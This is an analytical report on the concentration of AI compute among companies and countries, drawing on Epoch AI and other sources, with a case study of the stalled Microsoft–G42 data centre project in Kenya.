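Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so the figures include chips that are not yet running. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's new GB200 systems by months across the industry.

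Smuggling mainly affects the estimate for China. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts only legal purchases and chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute and raise the Chinese share to between 8 and 10%. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If so, smuggling hardly changes the share of the five largest owners.

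The institute credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, even though outside investors own part of it, because it wants to track who controls the chips. It warns against using its figures to value a company's assets. The count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves because there are few of them.

The conversion to H100-equivalents may be the least reliable part of these estimates for inference. It measures peak speed, but how fast a chip can run a model for users often depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, and in November 2026 it published a separate measure for inference. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A company with a modest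 share of H100-equivalents could therefore have a larger share of inference capacity if its chips are newer.

### Five owners and a long tail

Google is the largest owner by a wide margin. At the end of 2025 it held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its own TPUs provided three-quarters of its compute, while the other four depend more on Nvidia. Most of the remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and xAI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also mentions businesses that buy their own chips and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. Some of the 29% is in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies generally own. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to sovereign AI, a marketing term with no clear definition.

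Older articles give lower shares for the five firms. Epoch AI at one point put their share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%". A correction probably accounts for most of the change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the institute discovered it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. If the five firms held 14.2 million, correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million would raise their share from 68% to 71%. Because an error in one category can move the share this much, small changes in it may not reflect real changes in who owns compute.

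As of the end of November 2026, the series ran only through the fourth quarter of 2025, and sales since then do not show whether the 71% has risen or fallen. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half the computing power of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025. But some of the TPUs made in 2026 are for Anthropic, and Nvidia reported that customers outside the five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

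### A moderate score for a concentrated industry

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every owner's percentage share. A single owner of everything scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal owners score 100. Applied to AI compute at the end of 2025, with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the sum looks roughly like this:

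| Owner | Approximate share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 16% | 256 |
| Amazon | 13% | 169 |
| Meta | 11% | 121 |
| Oracle | 6% | 36 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| xAI | 3% | 9 |
| All others | 22% | at most about 50 |

Google's share comes directly from Epoch's estimates, and Meta's is calculated from its 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The split of the other 35 points among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is a rough inference from what each company bought, but an equal split would lower the index by only about 50. The upper limit in the last row is calculated as if all Chinese companies were one owner and nobody else had more than 1%.

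The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI compute, which is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share, is about 1,250. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The Justice Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. AI compute is in the lower half of that range, even though five firms own 71% of it.

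The HHI squares each firm's share, which gives most of the weight to the largest firm. Five equal owners with 71% between them would have 14.2% each and contribute 1,008 points. If one of them had 67% and the other four had 1% each, they would contribute almost 4,500. Only the HHI distinguishes these two cases, because the five-firm share is 71% in both. Compute stays below the HHI's highly concentrated range because Google has several large rivals.

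Still, the score probably makes the industry look more competitive than a customer would find it. The index treats owners as independent, but these owners do a lot of business with one another. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so CoreWeave's 4% was hardly a separate source of supply. Meta has agreed to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Merger guidelines also apply to markets, and a stock of chips isn't a market. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, so a start-up could not have rented chips from it. Anyone who needs tens of thousands of connected chips in one place has fewer sellers to choose from than the table suggests.

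### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 the institute published estimates of how much compute five leading developers had available for research, training and inference. The figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), are for December 2025:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
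| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

"Use" means that the developer could run its programs on the chips, though some may have been idle at times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence behind the five figures varies widely in quality.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the best because the company disclosed that its computing used 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The number of chips this power can run depends on their type. An H100 with its share of servers and networking needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs nearly 700 of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents. The institute assumes that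 OpenAI's mix of chips matches Nvidia's overall sales and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

The estimate for Anthropic is based largely on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or if its chips, many of which Amazon designed, were cheaper to rent. The institute widened the range because OpenAI may be biased about a competitor.

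The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, involves a good deal of guesswork. Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute was for the cloud business in 2025. The institute guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. The average is 46%, or about 1.58 million of the H100-equivalents that were running. DeepMind's true share could be between a third and two-thirds, so nobody outside Google knows whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

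Similarly, Meta probably used about half of its running chips to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram, and the rest went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed. The documentation's figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, is slightly higher than the launch table's, but this makes no practical difference to the total.

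A developer's compute total also depends partly on which chips are counted. OpenAI's figure excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which OpenAI doesn't control. Including them could raise the figure by up to a quarter. Anthropic's figure includes the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them. Those chips probably made up about a tenth of its total in 2025.

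### Why the biggest users are tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware in the table, most likely because they lack the money to buy it. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 1.5 times its revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors were already covering part of it. Microsoft's capital spending that year was about $110 billion and Google's about $90 billion, and profits from their long-established businesses could cover most of it. A developer that signs a long cloud contract, typically for five years, can use the hardware these companies buy and pay for it gradually.

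AI companies that rent compute depend on their cloud providers, and a provider that has built a campus for one tenant also depends to some extent on that tenant continuing to pay. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was its only or main user.

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also signed a deal to rent 110,000 chips to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, for $920 million a month from October.

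Anthropic has started to buy chips, placing orders worth $21 billion for TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026, with a target of 1 GW for 2026. That would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Outside investors are financing much of this expansion. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and that the first $35 billion, for Anthropic's gigawatt, closed in June. Such arrangements may make a chip's owner harder to identify than its user.

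### A third, or half, of the world's compute

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. What share of the world's compute that represents depends on what counts as the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers three possible totals for the end of 2025:

| World total | What it counts | Share of the five developers |
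|---|---|---|
| 20 million | All chips sold | 31% |
| 16 million | Chips running, if installation takes one quarter | 38% |
| 12 million | Chips running, if installation takes two quarters | 51% |

A three-month delay matters this much because the stock of AI compute was growing so fast. About a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the last three months of that year.

The estimates of use cover only running chips, so dividing them by 20 million, which includes chips that weren't running, makes the share too low. The 51% is probably a little too high. If installation took two quarters, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, and the estimates for their laboratories would fall. With the institute's parameters for a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total drops to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. The most defensible estimate is that the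 five used somewhat more than a third of the world's running AI compute, and probably less than half.

That leaves a lot of compute for other purposes. Advertising and recommendation systems use a large part of it, and the rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, video generation, biology and robotics. The developers' 38% and the owners' 71% can't be added together, because the two figures often count the same chip, such as one that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents.

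### What happens if the leaders keep growing faster

The developers' share has been rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a simple calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, which is near the top of the institute's estimate for the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year and the total triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3, or by a third, each year:

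share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The two companies' combined share of all AI compute in use would reach 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and more than 80% within five. The share would double in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)), which the institute rounds to 2.5.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. Sales of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and if that continues, growth of the total stock will slow towards that rate. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year while the leaders' compute still quadrupled, their share would double in a year and a half. If the leaders' growth also slowed, to threefold, doubling would take almost four years. If both grew at the same rate, the share wouldn't change.

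There was good evidence in 2026 that the leading companies would keep up their pace for a while. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

The leaders will eventually run out of other companies' compute to take over. Much of it is already committed under long contracts, which makes it expensive to obtain, and Google and Meta want chips for their own laboratories. Once the leaders use most of the total, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The institute thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically. The present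 owners may reach their limit earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would probably make them rely more on lenders and investors.

Two developers can take a larger share of the world's AI compute while the amount left for everyone else grows. In the institute's illustration, the leaders' share doubles in 2.4 years, but the world's total grows about fourteenfold, so the amount left for others grows more than tenfold. A university or a small company would probably notice higher prices first. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and the institute considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

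## Which countries host AI compute and which control it

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. These shares measure only where the chips are located, and control over them is divided differently.

### What "90%" counts

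Epoch AI published its figures for each country's share of AI compute in October 2026. It relies mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging (the step that encloses a finished chip and gives it its connections). For the chips China makes itself, it uses production data. The American lead is growing, with the United States taking 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

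Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Anyone who relied on Malaysia's records alone would place those chips in Malaysia.

China's official figures roughly match Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese-owned compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 exaflops for the end of that year. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so the forecast equals roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is also about a million.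 The match is partly luck, since the official total may include older chips and the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled ones.

The claim that the two countries hold 90% of AI compute probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a list of large AI computing clusters and found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total in March 2025. It is also less complete for China, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The 82% from customs records is a better current figure.

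The 75% figure describes where the clusters are located. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports it accurately, putting almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters "on American soil". But MUFG, a bank, writes in its newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) that the United States "controls" 75% of frontier AI compute, and the figure doesn't measure control.

A separate figure measures control. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, states that American and Chinese companies operate "more than 90 percent" of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. An Amazon data centre in Germany counts towards this figure but not towards the 90% from the list of clusters.

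People also quote 86% as the combined share of the United States and China. The figure most likely comes from the World Bank's *Compute*, where it is the share of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers in *high-income* countries, a group that excludes China. In June 2025 the United States had 175 of the 500 and China had 47, or 44% together. The list is also a poor measure of AI compute, because most scientific supercomputers were not built for AI training and many Chinese centres have stopped submitting results. China's share of the list fell from 32% in OECD figures from 2023 to 9% two years later, though its centres have probably not lost that many machines.

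Rankings that mix planned and working data centres are worse. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), by the hosting company TRG Datacenters, puts China seventh, with a third of India's compute. Voronoi's (2025) chart of the ranking puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI table that lists planned clusters along with working ones seems to explain these figures. It includes 20 million H100-equivalents for a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, and another 2.5 million for an earlier part of the same campus. Most of India's 1.2 million is probably a single planned site that the table puts at 1.1 million. China ranks low at least partly because little information exists about its plans.

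### Counting cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, maps AI compute by country using public information from cloud providers. Customers who rent chips from a large cloud provider have to choose a cloud region, and the provider's website shows which chips each region offers. The study covers every region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023. For each region, it records the country and whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips.

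Three of the five turned out to matter: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, which was then new. Nvidia had made the other two for China to comply with US export rules, but no region offered them. The census found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the chips:

| Location | Regions with GPUs | With V100s | With A100s | With H100s |
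|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 28 other countries | 52 | 45 | 21 | 1 |

A region can offer several types, so the columns overlap. The only H100s outside the United States were in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip available in each. They considered the A100 and H100 suitable for training AI models and the V100 adequate only for running them. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries offered A100s or H100s. The researchers called this group the **Compute North** because all but India belong to the rich "Global North". Another 13 countries had nothing better than V100s and formed the **Compute South**. These included Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland, the group's only Global North country. The remaining countries, where the six providers had no AI chips to rent, formed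 the **Compute Desert**. It included every country the researchers classified as lower-middle-income or low-income, along with some rich ones such as Norway.

US export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Chile had none. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies, and heard two main explanations. The first is that new chips may reach the American market first and spread later, in which case the gap will shrink. The second is that the concentration may last, because a developer in Chile can send a training job to a large American site with little loss of speed. Providers have reason to put chips near users only for inference, and weaker chips are good enough for that. The American share of new compute in 2026 is so far evidence against the first explanation.

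A later census by the same researchers added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 AI-equipped regions, China 22 and the EU 27.

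The two censuses don't show a reliable trend. The first found GPUs in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the later one found AI compute in only one South American country, Brazil. Either providers withdrew their old V100s or the researchers changed which chips they counted. A country can therefore move into the Compute Desert without losing any chips that developers would still want.

### What a list of regions leaves out

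The EU has slightly more regions in the census than the United States, but far less computing power. MUFG's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the EU's share at less than 5%. In the census, a region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with 50,000.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their interviewees for chip numbers, but none could or would provide them. The interviewees agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so better data would make the inequality look larger. The size of individual sites supports this view. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

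Colossus 2 is also a private cluster, so a census of public clouds doesn't cover it. Such a census also leaves out Meta's data centres and the capacity that a cloud company reserves for one large tenant. The 2023 census excluded Google's TPUs too, although Google is the largest owner of AI compute.

Government machines are also missing from the count, which can completely change the result for a small country. Finland had one cloud region in 2023 and no GPUs to rent there, which put it in the Compute Desert. But the Finnish town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. A Finnish scientist with time on LUMI was better off than one in a Compute North country who could only pay a cloud company.

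Governments could collect better data themselves. Norway now requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and the work they do.

### Poor countries neither host nor rent much

Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and almost none of its compute. The World Bank measured the capacity of co-location data centres, where customers install their own servers in a shared building. High-income countries had 77% of it in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Much of this capacity runs ordinary servers, and the richest companies keep their AI chips elsewhere, so the gap in AI compute is probably wider. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16% of the world's population, had 1% of co-location capacity and none of the 500 top-ranked supercomputers.

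Poor countries also rent little compute abroad, although they could do so without data centres of their own. The United States accounts for 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries almost none. These trade figures are incomplete, since the American total of $8.3 billion equals only 4% of the revenue of the three big cloud providers. Cost is an obvious obstacle. The World Bank quotes $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with H100 chips, or about $70,000 for a month of continuous use.

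### France by location, owner and chip vendor

In their paper on the later census, Hawkins and colleagues apply their three tests of compute sovereignty (location, owner and chip vendor), and France gets a different result on each.

France does well when compute is counted by location. In 2023 it had four cloud regions, one of which offered both V100 and A100 GPUs, so it belonged to the Compute North. Epoch AI's table also includes a one-gigawatt French campus, with about 500,000 chips, planned for 2028.

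France has a domestic cloud provider in the census, which most countries lack. According to ITPro, the paper found that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have data centres under domestic owners. France is almost certainly one of them because OVHcloud is French. But OVHcloud is tiny by industry standards. Its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion, according to the World Bank, while Amazon's cloud business took in $117 billion. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the census misses domestic ownership in countries whose providers are too small or too local to be included.

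France has no share of AI compute when it is counted by the chip vendor's home country, because no European company sells AI accelerators on a significant scale. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply the new campus, which would greatly improve France's position when compute is counted by location but leave the country just as dependent on American chips.

Only the United States and China are strong on all three counts, but even they rely on chips made in Taiwan, a weakness the tests don't measure. Taiwanese factories make the vast majority of the chips counted in the census, including those that American companies design.

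Which test matters most depends on what a government fears. If it worries that a damaged undersea cable could cut off its hospitals, it needs chips on its own soil, whoever owns them. If it fears that the US government might order American companies to stop serving foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, it needs a domestic owner. A domestic owner would help against a ban on chip exports only until the existing chips wore out. Each form of protection has drawbacks. Data centres, for example, use a lot of electricity, water and land, which Hawkins and colleagues count against a policy of attracting them.

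### Laws that follow the owner

The United States uses its legal power over its own companies to reach data abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law-enforcement agencies issue warrants for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

Richardson and colleagues used their catalogue of 775 foreign data-centre projects to estimate how much of the world's compute US law could reach. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States. To this they added the part of the remaining 46% that American companies operate, which they put at 48% because that was the American share of investment in their sample:

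0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

In projects with a reported AI purpose, American companies operated 56% of the investment, which raises the total to 80%.

The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres of all kinds, so Epoch AI's national shares of AI compute are a better basis for an estimate. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, and American companies operate 56% of the 18% outside both the United States and China, US law could reach about 82% of the total. The figure may be higher, because some projects' operators are unknown. Among the projects whose operators Richardson and colleagues could identify, the American share of investment was 75%, which would raise the estimate to about 86%. These estimates use investment as a proxy for chips and include projects that may never open, but most reasonable changes to the assumptions still give a result of roughly four-fifths.

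Chinese law reaches much less AI compute abroad than US law does. Chinese companies operated projects accounting for 5% of the investment in the sample, though Chinese projects are hard to document. They were the only identified operators, by value, in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, while American companies were the only ones in 26. Both were present in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. US export controls could also affect future GPU supplies to projects without an American operator, because an American company had designed the GPUs in every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

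The EU is trying to limit its exposure through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to keep non-EU providers from running the cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the act's four "sovereignty tiers", which set different standards of European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. For sensitive work, a data centre in Paris would presumably have to belong to a company like OVHcloud, and Amazon could not qualify just by building there.

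### Swiss companies and Vietnamese factories

Data centres also need memory, networking equipment, gases and many other inputs that a census of clouds doesn't record. The University of Cambridge's *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories and divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. A country holds a "position" in an element if a company headquartered there supplies it, or if it is mined, made or delivered there.

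Swiss companies hold nine positions, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms. The Oxford census is a poor guide to either country's part in AI. It recorded only V100s in Switzerland in 2023, and no cloud region from any of the six providers in Vietnam.

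The difference affects what each government can do. Switzerland has legal authority over companies that may do most of this work abroad. Vietnam can inspect, tax or close a plant, but a foreign parent company may decide what the plant makes and whether it stays. Liu and Turobov caution that neither position alone proves government control.

The count also gives every position equal weight. A country gets one position for an element whether it has ten companies that supply it or the world's only supplier. A country with one position could therefore have more bargaining power than a country with nine, if nobody else could replace what it sells.

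Many governments don't seem to know what positions they hold in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov compared those positions with 117 policy and regulatory documents. About a third of references to the supply chain concerned four elements: public subsidies, standards and governance venues, rules on hosting and data, and specialised or national datasets. The documents never mentioned a third of the 137 elements. A government that wants to bargain for compute, as Adams recommends for South Africa, may be overlooking some of what it could offer.

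## Whether a seat in AI governance brings data centres

Kenya has had several seats in AI governance. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and in November 2024 Kenya became the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. In May of that year, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had announced a $1 billion investment package for the country, including a very large data centre beside the Olkaria geothermal fields. In autumn 2026 the project was still stalled, and the people involved disagreed about why.

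### The plan for Olkaria

In March 2024 G42 signed a memorandum with a Kenyan company, EcoCloud, to build a geothermal data centre, as Mungadze (2024) reported in *Kenya gets $1bn digital support from Microsoft, G42*. The data centre would draw 100 MW at first and might grow to 1 GW, according to World-Energy. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 soon afterwards. Kenya's president, William Ruto, announced the project two months after the memorandum, on a state visit to Washington.

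Kenya's case is a better test of whether diplomatic attention brings compute than of whether a policy seat does. Nobody negotiates AI rules at a state visit, so the visit does not count as a policy seat. The American and Emirati governments helped draft the letter of intent that Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's technology ministry signed, and the American government wanted to counter Chinese influence in East Africa. If the data centre had opened on time, alliance politics would have explained it at least as well as Kenya's place on UN panels.

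The companies had promised less than the headlines suggested. G42 promised to "lead the arrangement" of the $1 billion, which means finding investors as well as spending its own money. The sum also had to cover language models, training, an innovation lab and internet connections. Microsoft's new Azure cloud region was to open within 24 months after binding contracts were signed. Press reports later counted the 24 months from the letter of intent, which gave a deadline of May 2026, but the two sides were still arguing over basic commercial terms that spring.

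For its part, Kenya promised to adopt a "cloud-first" policy, which encourages public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud but does not commit the government to buy any particular amount of cloud services. It also promised to create a "trusted data zone", where data from another country could be stored in Kenya but stay under that country's law. Without such an arrangement, Uganda or Tanzania might hesitate to store public records in Kenya.

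### Who would pay for unused capacity

Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya to commit to paying for a certain amount of data centre capacity every year, and the talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft requested, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* adds that Microsoft wanted Kenya to persuade neighbouring countries to buy capacity and to guarantee the network connections between them. John Tanui, the senior official at the technology ministry, replied that "there are some guarantees that the government cannot give". He said that cloud customers pay for what they use and that Kenya cannot decide what other governments will buy.

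The request makes sense from Microsoft's side. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) cites a forecast that Kenya's data-centre market will triple to $805 million a year by 2031, which means it is now worth roughly $270 million a year. A billion-dollar data centre would need a large share of that market or new customers. Tsado and Miller, who run organisations that promote African AI, warn that new data centres on the continent could sit empty unless demand grows too.

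A payment guarantee moves this risk from the company to the taxpayer. If Kenya promised to buy half the capacity but used only a tenth, it would pay for the unused remainder until the contract ended. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* describes such a contract as hard to defend while health and education budgets are under pressure. Kenya's Treasury apparently agreed. Officials told Semafor that the technology ministry sent it a concept note in 2025 seeking funding, which it did not approve. By August 2025, both sides knew that they would miss the May 2026 target.

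Adams wants South Africa to attach conditions to foreign data centres, reasoning that the companies need what the country has. In Kenya, however, Microsoft set the conditions. Kenya had geothermal energy and a willing president, but Microsoft could build elsewhere and didn't need to accept the risk.

### Whether Kenya had enough electricity

Ruto gave a different explanation, telling an audience in Nairobi in spring 2026 that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to switch on the data centre. He had made the same point to Kenyans in Doha in November 2025, putting the national supply at 2,300 MW and the data centre's needs at 1,000 MW (Kimani, 2026, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*).

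Figures from Kenya's energy regulator, which the business site Khusoko collected, make it possible to check this. The grid had 3,199.9 MW of installed capacity in December 2023, and it supplied 6,805 gigawatt-hours in the second half of that year. Spread evenly over the 4,416 hours of those six months, that is about 1,540 MW. The same division gives an average of about 690 MW for geothermal power. A data centre running at full load all day would then need these shares:

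| Compared with | Kenya's amount | First phase (100 MW) | Full site (1,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 3,200 MW | 3% | 31% |
| Ruto's figure for the whole country | 2,300 MW | 4% | 43% |
| Average electricity generated | 1,540 MW | 6% | 65% |
| Average geothermal electricity generated | 690 MW | 15% | 146% |

Ruto's "half the country" is a fair description of the power the full 1 GW site would have needed. The companies had promised to run it "entirely" on geothermal power, which would have taken more than all the geothermal electricity in Kenya. But the site was to open with a much smaller first phase. That phase would have taken 3% of installed capacity, or about 6% of average output, which is still a burden.

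The cost estimates also show that the $1 billion project and the 1,000 MW project were not the same project, although many articles treat them as one. Mwanaspoti gives construction costs of over $10 million per megawatt for an AI-ready data centre and over $20 million for one optimised for AI. At those prices, $1 billion buys at most 50 to 100 MW, and 1,000 MW costs at least $10 billion.

Kenya was also wasting power near the site. In the second half of 2023, the grid operator turned down 236 gigawatt-hours of generation, 72% of it geothermal, because the network could not absorb it. The lost geothermal generation averaged 38 MW, more than a third of what the first phase required. Khusoko concludes that a data centre at Olkaria would have needed new high-capacity transmission lines before it could run. That seems doubtful for the main supply, because a building beside the geothermal wells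 could have used electricity that the lines could not carry away. The data centre would still have needed a dependable backup, and Kenyan customers lost power for an average of almost nine hours a month.

These figures are three years old. Kimani writes that peak demand passed 3,000 MW in 2025, just below installed capacity, and that Ruto had spoken of daily power cuts between 5 and 10 p.m. If so, even 100 MW would be hard to supply in the evening. But the regulator put the peak at about 2,160 MW in late 2023, so demand would have had to grow by nearly 40% in two years, which would be remarkable. Ruto's figure of 2,300 MW looks more like a measure of peak demand, or of the power available to meet it, than of installed capacity.

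Electricity could have been a decisive obstacle if Microsoft insisted on a gigawatt from an early date, since Kenya could not have supplied that much. Mwanaspoti reports that the project's requirement rose from 60 MW to 1,000 MW so that it could serve the whole region, and that this "spooked" Kenya. However, the possible expansion to 1 GW was public before the state visit, so it can't have surprised Kenya much. The 60 MW figure may also belong to a different building, since NDTV mentions a separate 60 MW facility with EcoCloud that was still under negotiation.

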